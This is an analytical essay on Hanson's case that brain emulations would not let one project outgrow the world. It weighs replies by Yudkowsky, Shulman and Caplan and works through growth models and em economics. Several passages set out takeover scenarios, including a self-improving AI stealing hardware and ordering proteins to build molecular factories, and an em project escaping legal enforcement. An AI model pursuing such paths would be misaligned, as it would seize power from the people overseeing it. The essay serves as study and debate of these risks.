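# Why brain emulations need not cause a local intelligence explosion: Robin Hanson's argument and its critics

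## What are ems, and what do Hanson and his critics disagree about?

An em is a computer emulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think, talk and work as that person would. Nobody has made one. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that somebody will, perhaps within a century, and uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out what society would then be like. In his scenario, ems would take over most jobs, and their economy might double every few weeks, whereas the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years.

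Even with growth that fast, Hanson expects most of the world to speed up together, rather than whoever makes the first ems leaving everyone else behind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued against him since 2008 that machine intelligence could put one project, or one machine, in charge of everything. They disagree less about how fast growth would be than about how widely it would be shared.

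### What it takes to make an em

To make an em, somebody first has to scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections. Neuroscientists then need a model of each kind of cell, good enough to predict its output signals from its input signals. Finally, a computer has to run the cell models together, connected as in the scan, cheaply enough to make the em worth employing.

Making an em does not require knowing how the brain thinks, which is much of the idea's appeal. Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood, and this limits what owners can do with an em. They can make modest tweaks to its mind but cannot usefully redesign it. They can also copy it and change its speed. An employer can train one em for a job and then make a million copies. A "kilo-em" runs at a thousand times human speed, for roughly a thousand times the hardware cost.

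The blogger Scott Alexander was scathing about the state of brain emulation technology in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). He wrote that researchers could not yet convincingly simulate a nematode, a worm with very few neurons, and that a $1.3 billion attempt to simulate a small part of a rat brain had failed, partly for political reasons. He added that nobody knew how much small molecules or glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) matter to brain function.

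Mapping, at least, has advanced since then. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of a whole adult fruit-fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published one of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A wiring map is also only the scanning part of emulation. It shows which cells connect, but largely not how each cell responds.

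### Three claims inside one word

Hanson denies what Yudkowsky calls "foom". The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, and so on. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes the version called "hard takeoff" or "AI-go-FOOM". In this scenario, the first AI to get sustained returns from improving itself rewrites its own software, or buys or steals far more hardware. It can do this quickly because it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. By the time the easy gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories by email, and use them to make its own molecular factories.

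There are three claims in that story, and one can accept some without the others.

The idea of a local intelligence explosion combines claims about speed, locality and size. On speed, Alexander, summarising Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, says the whole process would take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Locality is the claim that a single project, tiny on a global scale, outgrows the rest of the world combined. Size is the claim that the process produces something vastly more capable than any person.

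Hanson accepts that growth would be very fast. An economy that doubles every month grows about a thousandfold in ten months. He also accepts that it would be large in one sense, since the em population might reach the trillions within a few years, though individual ems would remain recognisably human. But he denies that the growth would be local, because he expects it to be spread across many competing firms and cities that buy from one another.

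Yudkowsky makes much the same distinction, writing that a general economic speedup is a different thesis from an intelligence explosion. His example of a speedup is a 1998 paper by Hanson, which models an economy where computers can be freely converted into skilled labour by running em software. The economy's doubling time is on the order of months. But nobody in the model is smarter than any existing human, so the question of whether such a mind could invent a still smarter one doesn't arise.

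He explains what would make the difference using k, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through the fissions it causes. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below one. In the first man-made chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. This was slow enough to control only because a few of the neutrons came late, from fission products that took time to break down. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had been enough on their own to give the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

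Applied to minds, k measures how much further improvement each self-improvement produces. If k is below one, self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly above one, Yudkowsky calls the result "intelligence combustion", in which AI speeds up the world economy but no single AI matters much compared with billions of people. He attributes this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. An explosion requires k to be well above one and the gains to come quickly.

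The comparison captures speed well but locality rather poorly. A world full of competing AIs could have a k well above one, just as a single AI could, and Yudkowsky raises both possibilities. He also admits that his three cases combine several independent questions on a single scale. So a high k would not by itself refute Hanson. Yudkowsky also needs a reason why the returns would stay with whoever produced them.

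### UberTool and Engelbart

The main exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky began in November 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, which both men then wrote for. Most of it is in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, rather than with ems or AI.

People use tools to improve other tools. When tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A, all three can improve together, and very quickly if the loop is short and the help is strong. Hanson called these episodes "storms". They usually die out, and by his count no more than three in human history changed the growth rate of the world economy. He imagined a firm, UberTool, that claims to have found what it needs to start a storm. It plans to sell a few minor patents, keep the important improvements to itself, and use each generation of tools to make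 the next. Once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it plans to enter them and, in effect, take over the world. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The next day Hanson gave a real example. By 1962 Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had seen that computers were unusually good for improving the tools people use to improve computers, and he had a skilled team working on that plan. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email, years before almost anyone else had them. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never proposed to take over the world, but argued that if a head start on a self-improving technology were enough to gain a large advantage, Engelbart's team should have gained one.

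They did not. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Their tools do not seem to have made them extraordinarily productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that sending Engelbart forward in time to look at modern software would have helped. He thought that a good tool embodies thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. A team that isolates itself to protect its lead therefore loses access to most of what it needs.

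One failed case is weak evidence. The more useful part of the exchange came a few days later, when Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap widens when a design depends on a few crucial choices or when early wins make later wins easier. Leaked information, shared standards and suppliers who profit from the winner's success narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and complained mainly that Hanson should have called the post "Local vs. Global Takeoff". He then added several factors, including how differently the competitors are built and "recursivity", which is how fast a competitor's output turns back into resources, or into a changed structure, for the competitor itself. He thought these two, together with cumulative advantage, explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he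 understood recursivity, and could not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. His doubt about recursivity was fair, because Yudkowsky had named a difference between Engelbart and an AI without measuring it.

Yudkowsky devoted a post to recursivity on 26 November, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", which *[SEQ RERUN] Engelbart* summarises. The mouse made people somewhat more productive, but not much better at producing further productivity gains, because the people using Engelbart's tools still had the same brains. An AI that rewrites itself improves the system that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky expected such a process to stay flat below some threshold and to go foom above it, with little in between that resembled ordinary economic progress.

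This answer seriously weakens Hanson's example. Engelbart's failure is evidence about feedback loops that run through unchanged human minds, but Yudkowsky was talking about loops that don't. Ems have features of both cases. Their minds are human and nearly fixed, so an em project resembles Engelbart's. But the project can produce more workers, faster workers, and the hardware they run on, all of which feed directly back into the project.

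The two men met again in June 2011 for a debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and the motion is the clearest statement of their disagreement. According to Hanson's account in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, it was that "intelligence explosion first-movers" would quickly control "a much larger fraction of their new world" than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. Both could expect very rapid change and still disagree about the motion, which concerned only how much of the new world the first-movers would control. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, but the margins were small and twenty fewer people voted the second time, so little can be concluded from the result.

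The passage on the "intelligence explosion" in Hanson's book, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes at length in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, is about self-improving AI, though readers can easily mistake it for his argument about ems. In it, Hanson gives fifteen quick reasons to doubt that an AI system will modify its own mental architecture and overtake the world within days to months. His argument about ems comes from the book's account of how an em economy grows and from a 2008 post, "Emulations Go Foom". The researcher Carl Shulman replied to that post with the harder objection that a project could set its ems to improving ems. The two arguments need separate treatment because a million copied engineers could matter a great deal even if clever architecture does not.

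### What if AI comes first?

The world this dispute is about may never arrive. The scenario in Hanson's book requires ems to come well before other kinds of human-level AI, and he guesses that when ems appear, other AI will be less than halfway to human ability. His Overcoming Bias post *Researcher Returns Diminish* gives an example in which other AI is three centuries away at present growth rates, or twenty doublings of the economy. If ems arrive at the midpoint, ten doublings remain, and an em economy that doubles monthly would complete them in ten months. Fast ems would experience those months as at least ten centuries, long enough to count as an age.

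In his 2016 Slate Star Codex review, Alexander disputed Hanson's assumption that ems will arrive before other human-level AI. AI researchers had predicted in surveys that human-level AI was less than fifty years away. Hanson instead relied on informal conversations with experts, who said their fields had covered only 5 to 10% of the distance in twenty years, and he extrapolated from this to centuries. Yet he accepted an estimate of about one century for ems, and as far as Alexander could tell, he had not asked a single neuroscientist. Alexander also argued that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology; the Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, did not flap its wings.

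Replying in *Alexander on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson claimed expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge change, but less on how likely that was. This is a fair defence of the book, but it doesn't challenge Alexander's view of the likelihood.

Hanson argues that ems will come first because a mind is like a city, a language or a legal code, with many details that have adapted to one another over a long time. Building a new one from scratch, he reasons, takes far more work than taking over an old one whole. On this ground he bet Joshua Fox, at even odds, that emulations would be the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to dominate. The bet is settled when non-biological minds of at least human level first control more computing power than ordinary human brains do. Hanson wins if minds derived from emulations then control most of that power, and otherwise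 Fox wins. The loser pays whatever $3,000 put into an S&P 500 fund at the time of the bet has become. Today's language models have taken over an enormous amount of human detail, as Hanson said a winner would, but they got it from text rather than brain scans.

In 2022 Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that machine learning had progressed so much faster than brain uploading that Hanson's position was probably less relevant than it had been in 2008. Forecasters agree with him. Hanson has another bet, with Matthew Barnett, on whether ems will come before "de novo" AGI, the kind that engineers build without copying a brain. Barnett posted the bet as a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and the 71 people who had answered gave Hanson a 3% chance. A broader Metaculus question, on whether mind uploading will happen before AGI, stood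 at 1% in a list beside a question from will_aldred (2024).

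## How could an em economy double every month?

Hanson argues that an em economy could double every month because it could make workers as quickly as it makes machines. In today's economies, a firm can order a hundred more lathes and have them within months, but a skilled machinist takes about twenty years to raise and train. As capital (machines, buildings and other things made for use in production) grows, there are fewer workers for each machine, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. An em is a file plus a computer to run it on, and factories make computers. Labour can therefore grow along with capital, which removes the shortage of workers.

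### The arithmetic

Economists often describe production with a formula like this one:

$$Y = A K^{a} L^{1-a}$$

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent a measures how much capital matters, and a common value is one third. At that value, doubling capital alone multiplies output by the cube root of two, a gain of 26 percent, and doubling output would take eight times as much capital. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, and doubling both again doubles it again.

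The economy's doubling time then depends on how fast machines and ems can together produce more of themselves. If their combined stock grows by 100 percent a month, after replacing whatever has worn out, the economy doubles in a month. At 10 percent a month, doubling takes 7.3 months, and at 2 percent it takes 35 months.

A stays fixed throughout. No em gets cleverer, and no firm has to be ahead of the others, since the stock could belong to a million firms that all grow at the same rate. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson describes em growth as "driven less by innovation, and more by em population growth". He also doesn't think that running ems faster would help much, and lists that idea among the myths about growth. A faster em needs extra hardware, which comes out of the same stock.

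To double every month, an economy has to duplicate nearly everything in it within a month, including the power stations and chip plants. One can check whether this is possible by studying factories, without knowing anything about brains.

### How fast can factories copy themselves?

Hanson's evidence in the book starts with 3D printers, some of which could already print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times longer, in five weeks. He inferred that today's manufacturing could replicate itself in a few weeks to a few months, and assumed one month for the rest of the book.

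Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, quoted this passage in a June 2016 review on Econlib and called monthly-or-faster doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He thought the printer argument had some superficial appeal, but that hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, regulation, natural resources and good locations, would get in the way. He wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world economy's growth rate.

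Neither man measured the bottlenecks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) tries to measure the physical ones, using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. It adds data on how much equipment each sector needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. It assumes that robots and AI replace every worker and that technology otherwise stays the same. These data and assumptions determine the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if it reinvested all its output. The table gives the resulting doubling times in months, with each row adding one more obstacle to those above it.

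| Obstacles counted | Plants staffed day and night, with realistic downtime | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| None; labour is free | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 | 7 |
| Time to build and install | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 26 | 15 |

Even the first row is far from a one-month doubling time. With construction delays included, x is about 5 to 8 percent a month, so Hanson's figure requires capital that copies itself roughly nine to fourteen times faster than present methods allow. But the comparison is worse for Caplan, who would have been amazed by growth twice as fast as today's. An economy that doubled every fourteen months would be growing about thirteen times as fast.

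The printer argument goes wrong because it counts only the printer's own parts. Somebody also has to make the plastic, metal and electricity, and build the plants that produce them. An input-output table includes this whole chain.

Natural resources are an obstacle, though a smaller one than Caplan supposed. Poorer metal ores would lengthen the doubling time by little more than a week. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times the size would largely exhaust the reserves. An economy running entirely on solar or nuclear power would double in about a year and a half, not counting construction delays. The mix of industries would also have to change. Machinery, now about 1 percent of US output, would make up 17 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, and the shift would take several years.

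These estimates could change a good deal if the workers were ems. The calculation assumes that a computer doing about a million billion operations a second can match a brain's performance, but simulating a brain cell by cell might take far more. If robots and computers both cost ten times as much, the second row's estimate rises from eleven months to eighteen. Doubling could also be faster than estimated, because the calculation holds technology fixed and physics allows much faster methods. Thin solar panels designed to last one year, rather than twenty-five, might generate as much energy as it took to make them within weeks. It is harder to say whether chips and machine tools, which have much longer supply chains, could ever reproduce that fast. A monthly doubling time therefore seems to need a lot of innovation in manufacturing, though not necessarily in minds.

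### What three growth modes can show

Hanson also reaches this figure without considering engineering, by extrapolating from past growth. The forager population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. Growth sped up 250-fold in the first transition and 67-fold in the second. If the next era speeds up by a similar factor, its economy will double every three weeks to three months.

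Hanson has usually given a shorter range. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes from his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he expected a 60- to 250-fold speedup and a doubling time of a week to a month. Those factors give that range if one starts from a doubling time of about six years, which one of his own curves gives for industry, but not if one starts from fifteen.

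In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted two growth curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most of these were population estimates, converted to output by assuming that people lived near subsistence. The first curve adds up four steady growth processes, the last of which doubles every 15 years. The second combines three and lets each give way gradually to the next. In the second, industry's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years, and the world economy still grows more slowly than that only because the transition from farming is incomplete.

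The two curves fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, but give very different forecasts. If past jumps repeat, the next doubling time is 1.3 to 2.3 weeks under the blended curve and anywhere from eighteen days to four years under the sum. Hanson preferred the blend. But when he refitted both using only data up to 1900 and projected growth over the following century, the sum came closer to the actual 37-fold increase, giving 35-fold compared with 22-fold for the blend. He also tried to date the next transition by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar amount of growth. Two of the dates he got from the blended curve were 1976 and 1996.

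The record supports the idea that growth can jump by a large factor, because it seems to have done so twice, but it doesn't determine the size of a third jump even to within a factor of a hundred. Hanson has mostly acknowledged this uncertainty. In the *Introduction* he says his predictions rest on "poorly understood empirical regularities taken from only a few data points", and in another version of the growth-modes paper he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode. A later, looser version of his estimate, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, has the economy doubling "every few months or faster".

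The two routes also assume different causes of growth. Hanson explains the earlier jumps by new ways of spreading innovations, such as settled farming with long-distance trade, and later networks of specialists. But he expects em growth to come mainly from copying workers and machines. Even a firm historical pattern would be weak evidence about whether copying can produce the next jump.

Hanson's appeal to history works better as a reply to Caplan, who had argued that almost all fantastic claims are false and that this one deserved a prior probability near zero. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson pointed out that one could also have used bottlenecks to rule out the farming and industrial jumps, since obstacles delayed both eras until people overcame them. He asked whether Caplan really believed that nobody would ever remove the obstacles to em growth, even when doing so might let a city or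 nation quickly dominate the world. This is a good answer to the claim that growth could barely double, but it doesn't support the one-month figure. It is also in tension with Hanson's view that growth would spread widely, since the incentive he cites is that one place could get far ahead.

### Why Hanson's formal model is slower

Hanson's only full mathematical treatment on this question gives a doubling time of eighteen months, not one. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), uses a production formula with three inputs:

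$$Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}$$

L is labour, which people or machines can supply, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital. He sets the exponents at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. The human population grows 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. While machine workers are too expensive to use, the economy grows 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years, much as the real one does. Once they are cheap enough to replace people, growth rises to 45 percent a year:

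$$\frac{0.01 + 0.27 \times 0.347}{1 - 0.77} \approx 0.45$$

In the top line, 0.01 is general technological progress, 0.27 is the combined exponent on labour and computers, and 0.347 is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. In the bottom line, 0.77 is the sum of all three exponents.

The model's exponents add up to only 0.77, which is the main reason for the gap between the model and the book. Doubling every input raises output by just 71 percent, so growth from copying alone fades. Long-run growth would stop without technological progress, and cheaper computers account for about nine tenths of the formula's numerator. The book's mechanism needs the exponents to add up to something near one. The denominator is then close to zero, the formula breaks down, and growth is limited by how quickly factories can work. The 1998 model leaves out factory speed because it assumes that new capital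 appears instantly.

Hanson meant these assumptions to be conservative, and the results are very sensitive to them. When he raised the exponents by a fifth, bringing their sum to 0.92, the doubling time fell below six months. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on whether doubling the inputs would double output. It might for a while if land and raw materials were still plentiful, as Hanson expects they would be early in the em era.

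### Leftover tasks and accelerating growth

Caplan also objected that if ems are bad at any crucial task, people will have to do it at their usual speed. In Hanson's model, if human-only work keeps an exponent of 0.05, a fifth of labour's original 0.25, the economy doubles every 27 months rather than every 18.

The loss could be much greater. In formulas of this kind, plenty of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. The growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that production is more like a chain, whose weakest links hold back the rest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that, in their calculations, AI raises output by about 4 percent by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

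*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which growth can keep accelerating instead of settling at a new steady rate, so that modelled output becomes infinite within a finite time. The model has several sectors, and research in one can make research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if this feedback is strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas as the easy ones run out. Hanson had noticed something similar in 1998. When he let technology improve with production experience, giving machines just 4 percent of labour's share was enough to remove any steady growth rate.

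The 2026 model also has a low threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model by the same four economists, puts the threshold at 13 percent of tasks if automation is equal across all sectors. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. In one simulation, AI automates all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and the singularity arrives within six years.

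The four say that their 13 percent figure assumes there are no weak links. They agree that bottlenecks matter, but show that explosive growth is still possible if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. They add that an economy only just past the threshold might still take many decades to explode, and that physical limits on building computers could slow growth.

Ems would easily pass a 13 percent threshold, since a good em can do any mental job its original could. For the same reason, the weak-links objection is much less damaging to Hanson's argument than to predictions of explosive growth from AI that can do only some jobs. A few tasks might stay human by law, or because customers want a person. The most important weak links in an em economy would be physical, such as power plants and chip factories. With present methods, these would keep the doubling time closer to a year than a month.

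## Would the first team to make ems run away from the rest?

Hanson thinks the first team to make ems would not run away from the rest. He reached this conclusion by imagining the race to make the first em, and published the forecast as "Emulations Go Foom" on 22 November 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint it with the comments, where much of the argument took place.

Exclusive rights to an em that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so even a trillion-dollar project with a 1 percent chance of success might be worthwhile for society. Hanson doubted that anyone with a trillion dollars to spend would believe the people asking for it. But once such a project cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and others would learn from their failures what to avoid. Eventually one group would produce an em that was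 clearly sane and cooperative.

Hanson could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected rival teams to use similar methods. He found it hard to see how the leading team could be much more than a year ahead.

The first em might well cost too much to employ. Its makers would look for shortcuts in the simulation, checking each time that the em stayed sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several factors of ten quite easily, and then to find further savings much harder. Somebody would start selling ems once they cost much less than the wages of some profession. Selling would risk leaks, but he thought the revenue would be irresistible. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept ems, which would give other teams time to overtake the first. Eventually the whole economy would speed up and settle into a new growth rate.

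Hanson expected unequal gains. He thought the leader might make many trillions, and that one nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. In the book's second chapter, he says that farming and then industry each spread their gains more widely than the transition before, because laggards got better at imitating the leaders. He expected the em transition to reverse this trend, with copies of a tiny fraction of humans dominating the new society. That could happen without any single firm or project becoming dominant.

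### How much can anyone improve an em?

In the book, owners can make only modest tweaks to an em's mind. Hanson assumes about a thousand useful tweaks, and says owners might also enlarge or shrink particular brain regions. Most of the early savings would therefore come from running the same mind more cheaply.

Yudkowsky thought this was unstable. To him, ems alone were only people in silicon, and a world full of them would be "more of the same but faster". But he thought anyone who could make an em a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane would probably understand it well enough to upgrade it too. Hanson replied that he was measuring the savings against a first em that would probably be far more detailed than necessary.

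That is a good answer for the first few factors of ten. Engineers could find out by trial and error that an em works just as well without some of the chemistry, and they would not need to know how it thinks. Once the excess detail is gone, this method stops working, and further savings probably do need the kind of understanding Yudkowsky had in mind. However, Shulman's objection applies even if nobody ever upgrades an em.

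### Ems hired to make ems cheaper

Shulman replied in his own post the same day, pointing out that a billion-dollar project might employ a few thousand researchers of mixed quality. Once an em costs less than a human engineer, the project can copy its best people instead of hiring more. An em running at high speed can learn a new field sooner than the project could recruit an expert in it. The project can then make as many copies of the trained em as its computers can run, so it no longer lacks experts.

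Shulman wrote the feedback as an equation:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \cdot e(s)$$

Here s is the research done so far on em design, in researcher-years, h is the project's hardware, and e is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research reduces the hardware each em needs, so the same hardware can run more researchers, who do more research.

The outcome depends on how strongly e responds to s, which he did not specify. Suppose that e is proportional to s<sup>r</sup>, where r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and that the project has already done 10,000 researcher-years of work and can run 1,000 em researchers. These illustrative assumptions are not Shulman's.

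| Returns to research (r) | Growth in efficiency | With a thousand times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Doubles in 20 years, then in another 40 | Doubles in 7 days, then in another 15 |
| 1 | Doubles every 6.9 years | Doubles every 2.5 days |
| 2 | Becomes infinite after 10 years | Becomes infinite after 3.7 days |

A real project would never reach infinity, since there must be some limit to how cheaply a computer can simulate a brain.

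In this version of Shulman's model, extra hardware changes the speed of growth, but only r determines whether growth accelerates. His conclusion that a large enough stock of hardware would turn slow improvement into an explosion is therefore not quite right here. But this supports Hanson less than it might seem. With r at 0.5 and a thousand times the hardware, progress slows from the first day, yet efficiency still rises tenfold in a little over two months and about fiftyfold in a year. A thousandfold gain takes twenty years. This is much like Hanson's own forecast of easy savings followed by hard ones, except that many of the easy savings come within the one-year lead he allows.

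Hanson's later writing on research offers a better objection. He says that wherever anyone has measured it, progress seems to rise with roughly the square root of the number of researchers. If so, a thousand times as many ems would do only about 32 times as much research. In the example with r at 0.5, efficiency would rise 2.2-fold in the first year instead of fiftyfold, and growth would accelerate only if r were above two.

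A project could avoid some of this crowding by running its ems faster instead of making more of them. A thousand engineers who think a thousand times faster don't duplicate one another's work any more than before. Their experiments would mostly be trial runs of ems, which faster hardware would also speed up. But the trials would compete with the engineers for computers.

No em software exists on which to measure r, so the closest evidence comes from AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from empirical evidence that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns, meaning r could be above one. For ems, r is probably lower, because em engineers have to preserve a mind they don't understand, while AI researchers can change almost anything about their systems. It is also likely to fall as engineers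 run out of excess detail to remove. Shulman's feedback could still matter a great deal in the first year without ever becoming explosive.

### Wholesale and retail

The equation could describe either one secretive project or a whole world in which everybody hires ems from everybody else, so it doesn't show who would benefit.

Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". Making ems might make a firm rich, he said, but other rich firms could invest in research too. Yudkowsky answered that whoever had the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research. The leader would get its ems at wholesale prices while everyone else paid retail, he argued, and its advantage would keep growing. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky should review the concept of opportunity cost.

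Suppose an em costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $100. A firm that uses the em for its own research gives up $100 an hour in rent, so the research costs the firm as much as it would cost a customer. Hanson added that if firms gained a big advantage by buying from themselves at cost, they would form large cooperatives to do it. But breaking up a conglomerate, he said, usually makes it more efficient.

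Hanson is right if the leader is short of hardware, because every em it puts on research is one it cannot rent out. But he is wrong about a monopolist that can easily get more computers. Such a firm limits how many ems it rents out, because each extra one lowers the price of the rest. It stops when one more would add no more revenue than the $10 it costs to run. After that, an extra em for its own research costs the firm about $10, while a customer still pays $100. Yudkowsky's wholesale advantage is therefore real for as long as the monopoly lasts.

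Shulman also questioned whether the leader would sell ems at all. While only the leader knew how to make cheap ems, its research spending would earn far more than anyone else's. Selling the technology would risk losing the secret, so even a firm that cared only about profit might prefer to wait and improve its product. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies sell services and keep their source code private.

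The economist James Miller, who also wrote a guest post for the debate, defended Hanson by arguing that a rival with a worse design but good long-term prospects could borrow as much as it needed, so the leader would have no financial advantage. Shulman replied that lenders would have to trust the courts to make borrowers repay, and that the courts could not enforce a debt against a firm that had carried out its own intelligence explosion. Even with enough money, a rival's researchers would still work at human speed until it could make cheap ems or hire them. If the leader rents out its ems widely, other teams can hire them and speed up as well, so the leader's advantage depends heavily on whether Hanson is right that the revenue would be irresistible.

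### Secrets, governments and loyal copies

Hanson relied heavily on leaks to argue that the first team would not run away from the rest. He said early humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy them, whereas human projects leak information all the time. In the 2011 debate he gave the example of Silicon Valley, where firms accept that departing staff will take secrets with them because the firms also learn from the people they hire. Shulman replied that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. He mentioned Google, the hedge fund Renaissance and the Manhattan Project, which leaked to the Soviet Union through communist sympathisers but kept its secrets better from Germany.

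A few months might be enough for the feedback Shulman described. A project staffed by copies would lose few of them to competitors, which removes the main kind of leak in Hanson's example. But anyone who stole a single em would get everything the copied engineer knew.

Shulman didn't think governments would leave a private firm alone for long. Ems would push wages below what a human needs to live on and upset the military balance, and he thought an American or Chinese president who understood this would very likely nationalise the project. The government could then give it a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of ems. If the firm escaped notice, he suggested it could raise money by selling music, games and books online through an existing company, or by secretly approaching a few dozen billionaires and chief executives.

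It is hard to believe that a team could run a million ems in secret. If each em cost $100,000 a year to run, slightly less than many engineers cost, a million would cost $100 billion a year. A firm could hardly earn that much from anonymous novels without somebody noticing. A government could pay for it, but a country that already owned much of the world's computing power would be very different from the tiny project in Yudkowsky's scenario.

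Hanson said that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He saw ems as one more technology that beats its competitors by costing less, and so as no special reason for war. Shulman replied that he did not think peace was impossible, and that he would prefer treaties backed by inspections. Miller worried that the American and Chinese militaries might each have reason to rush even if both wanted to go slowly. Hanson's comparison is less reassuring because ems could staff an army, which other cost-cutting technologies cannot do.

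They also disagreed about whether copies would stay loyal. Shulman argued that copying one carefully chosen person would produce a cartel with unprecedented "cohesion and scale". Hanson asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight, or ideologues split into factions. Shulman replied that the project could test its copies exhaustively and replace any whose values drifted with an earlier saved version. His 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, took the idea further, arguing that competition would favour groups of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, but they might also help solve global coordination problems.

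By the time he wrote the book, Hanson's view was somewhat closer to Shulman's. He expects ems to trust their clan (all the copies of one person) more than people trust their families or identical twins. He also expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, and he relies on competition among them to prevent a single cartel. But the first project might start with ems of only a few people, and for a while there might be no other clans to compete with.

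### The threshold Hanson conceded

Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* says that "even Robin Hanson admits" that emulation would lead to something like a local foom. Its evidence is a short exchange from the 2011 debate, in which Hanson replies "Exactly" to Yudkowsky's claim that the quality of an em would jump sharply once the technology was good enough, causing a "centralized economic shock".

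Hanson had raised this scenario himself, and the longer transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky includes a condition that the quotation leaves out. He said that an almost-correct emulation is useless, while a correct one works as well as a person. If computing is already very cheap when a team makes the first correct emulation, that team can make a great many ems at once, and the danger is real. He thought this was relatively unlikely, because he expected computing still to be expensive when everything else was ready. In that case the first ems would not give their makers "this huge economic power".

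Hanson's condition concerns h in Shulman's equation, the amount of hardware available when the loop starts. Miller described the safer case in 2008. In his example, the first em runs on rented computers worth billions of dollars and takes ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Everyone then has years to prepare while computing gets cheaper.

In the book, Hanson distinguishes three cases, depending on which technology is ready last. If computers come last, people see the transition coming and many take part. If scanning comes last, people see it coming but few take part. If cell models come last, few take part and nobody sees it coming. Progress so far weakly suggests that cell models will come last, because researchers have got further with wiring maps than with cell models, and computing keeps getting cheaper. But nobody has yet scanned a human brain in enough detail, so the order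 could still change. Hanson's policy advice includes speeding up work on cell models.

### What is a year's lead worth?

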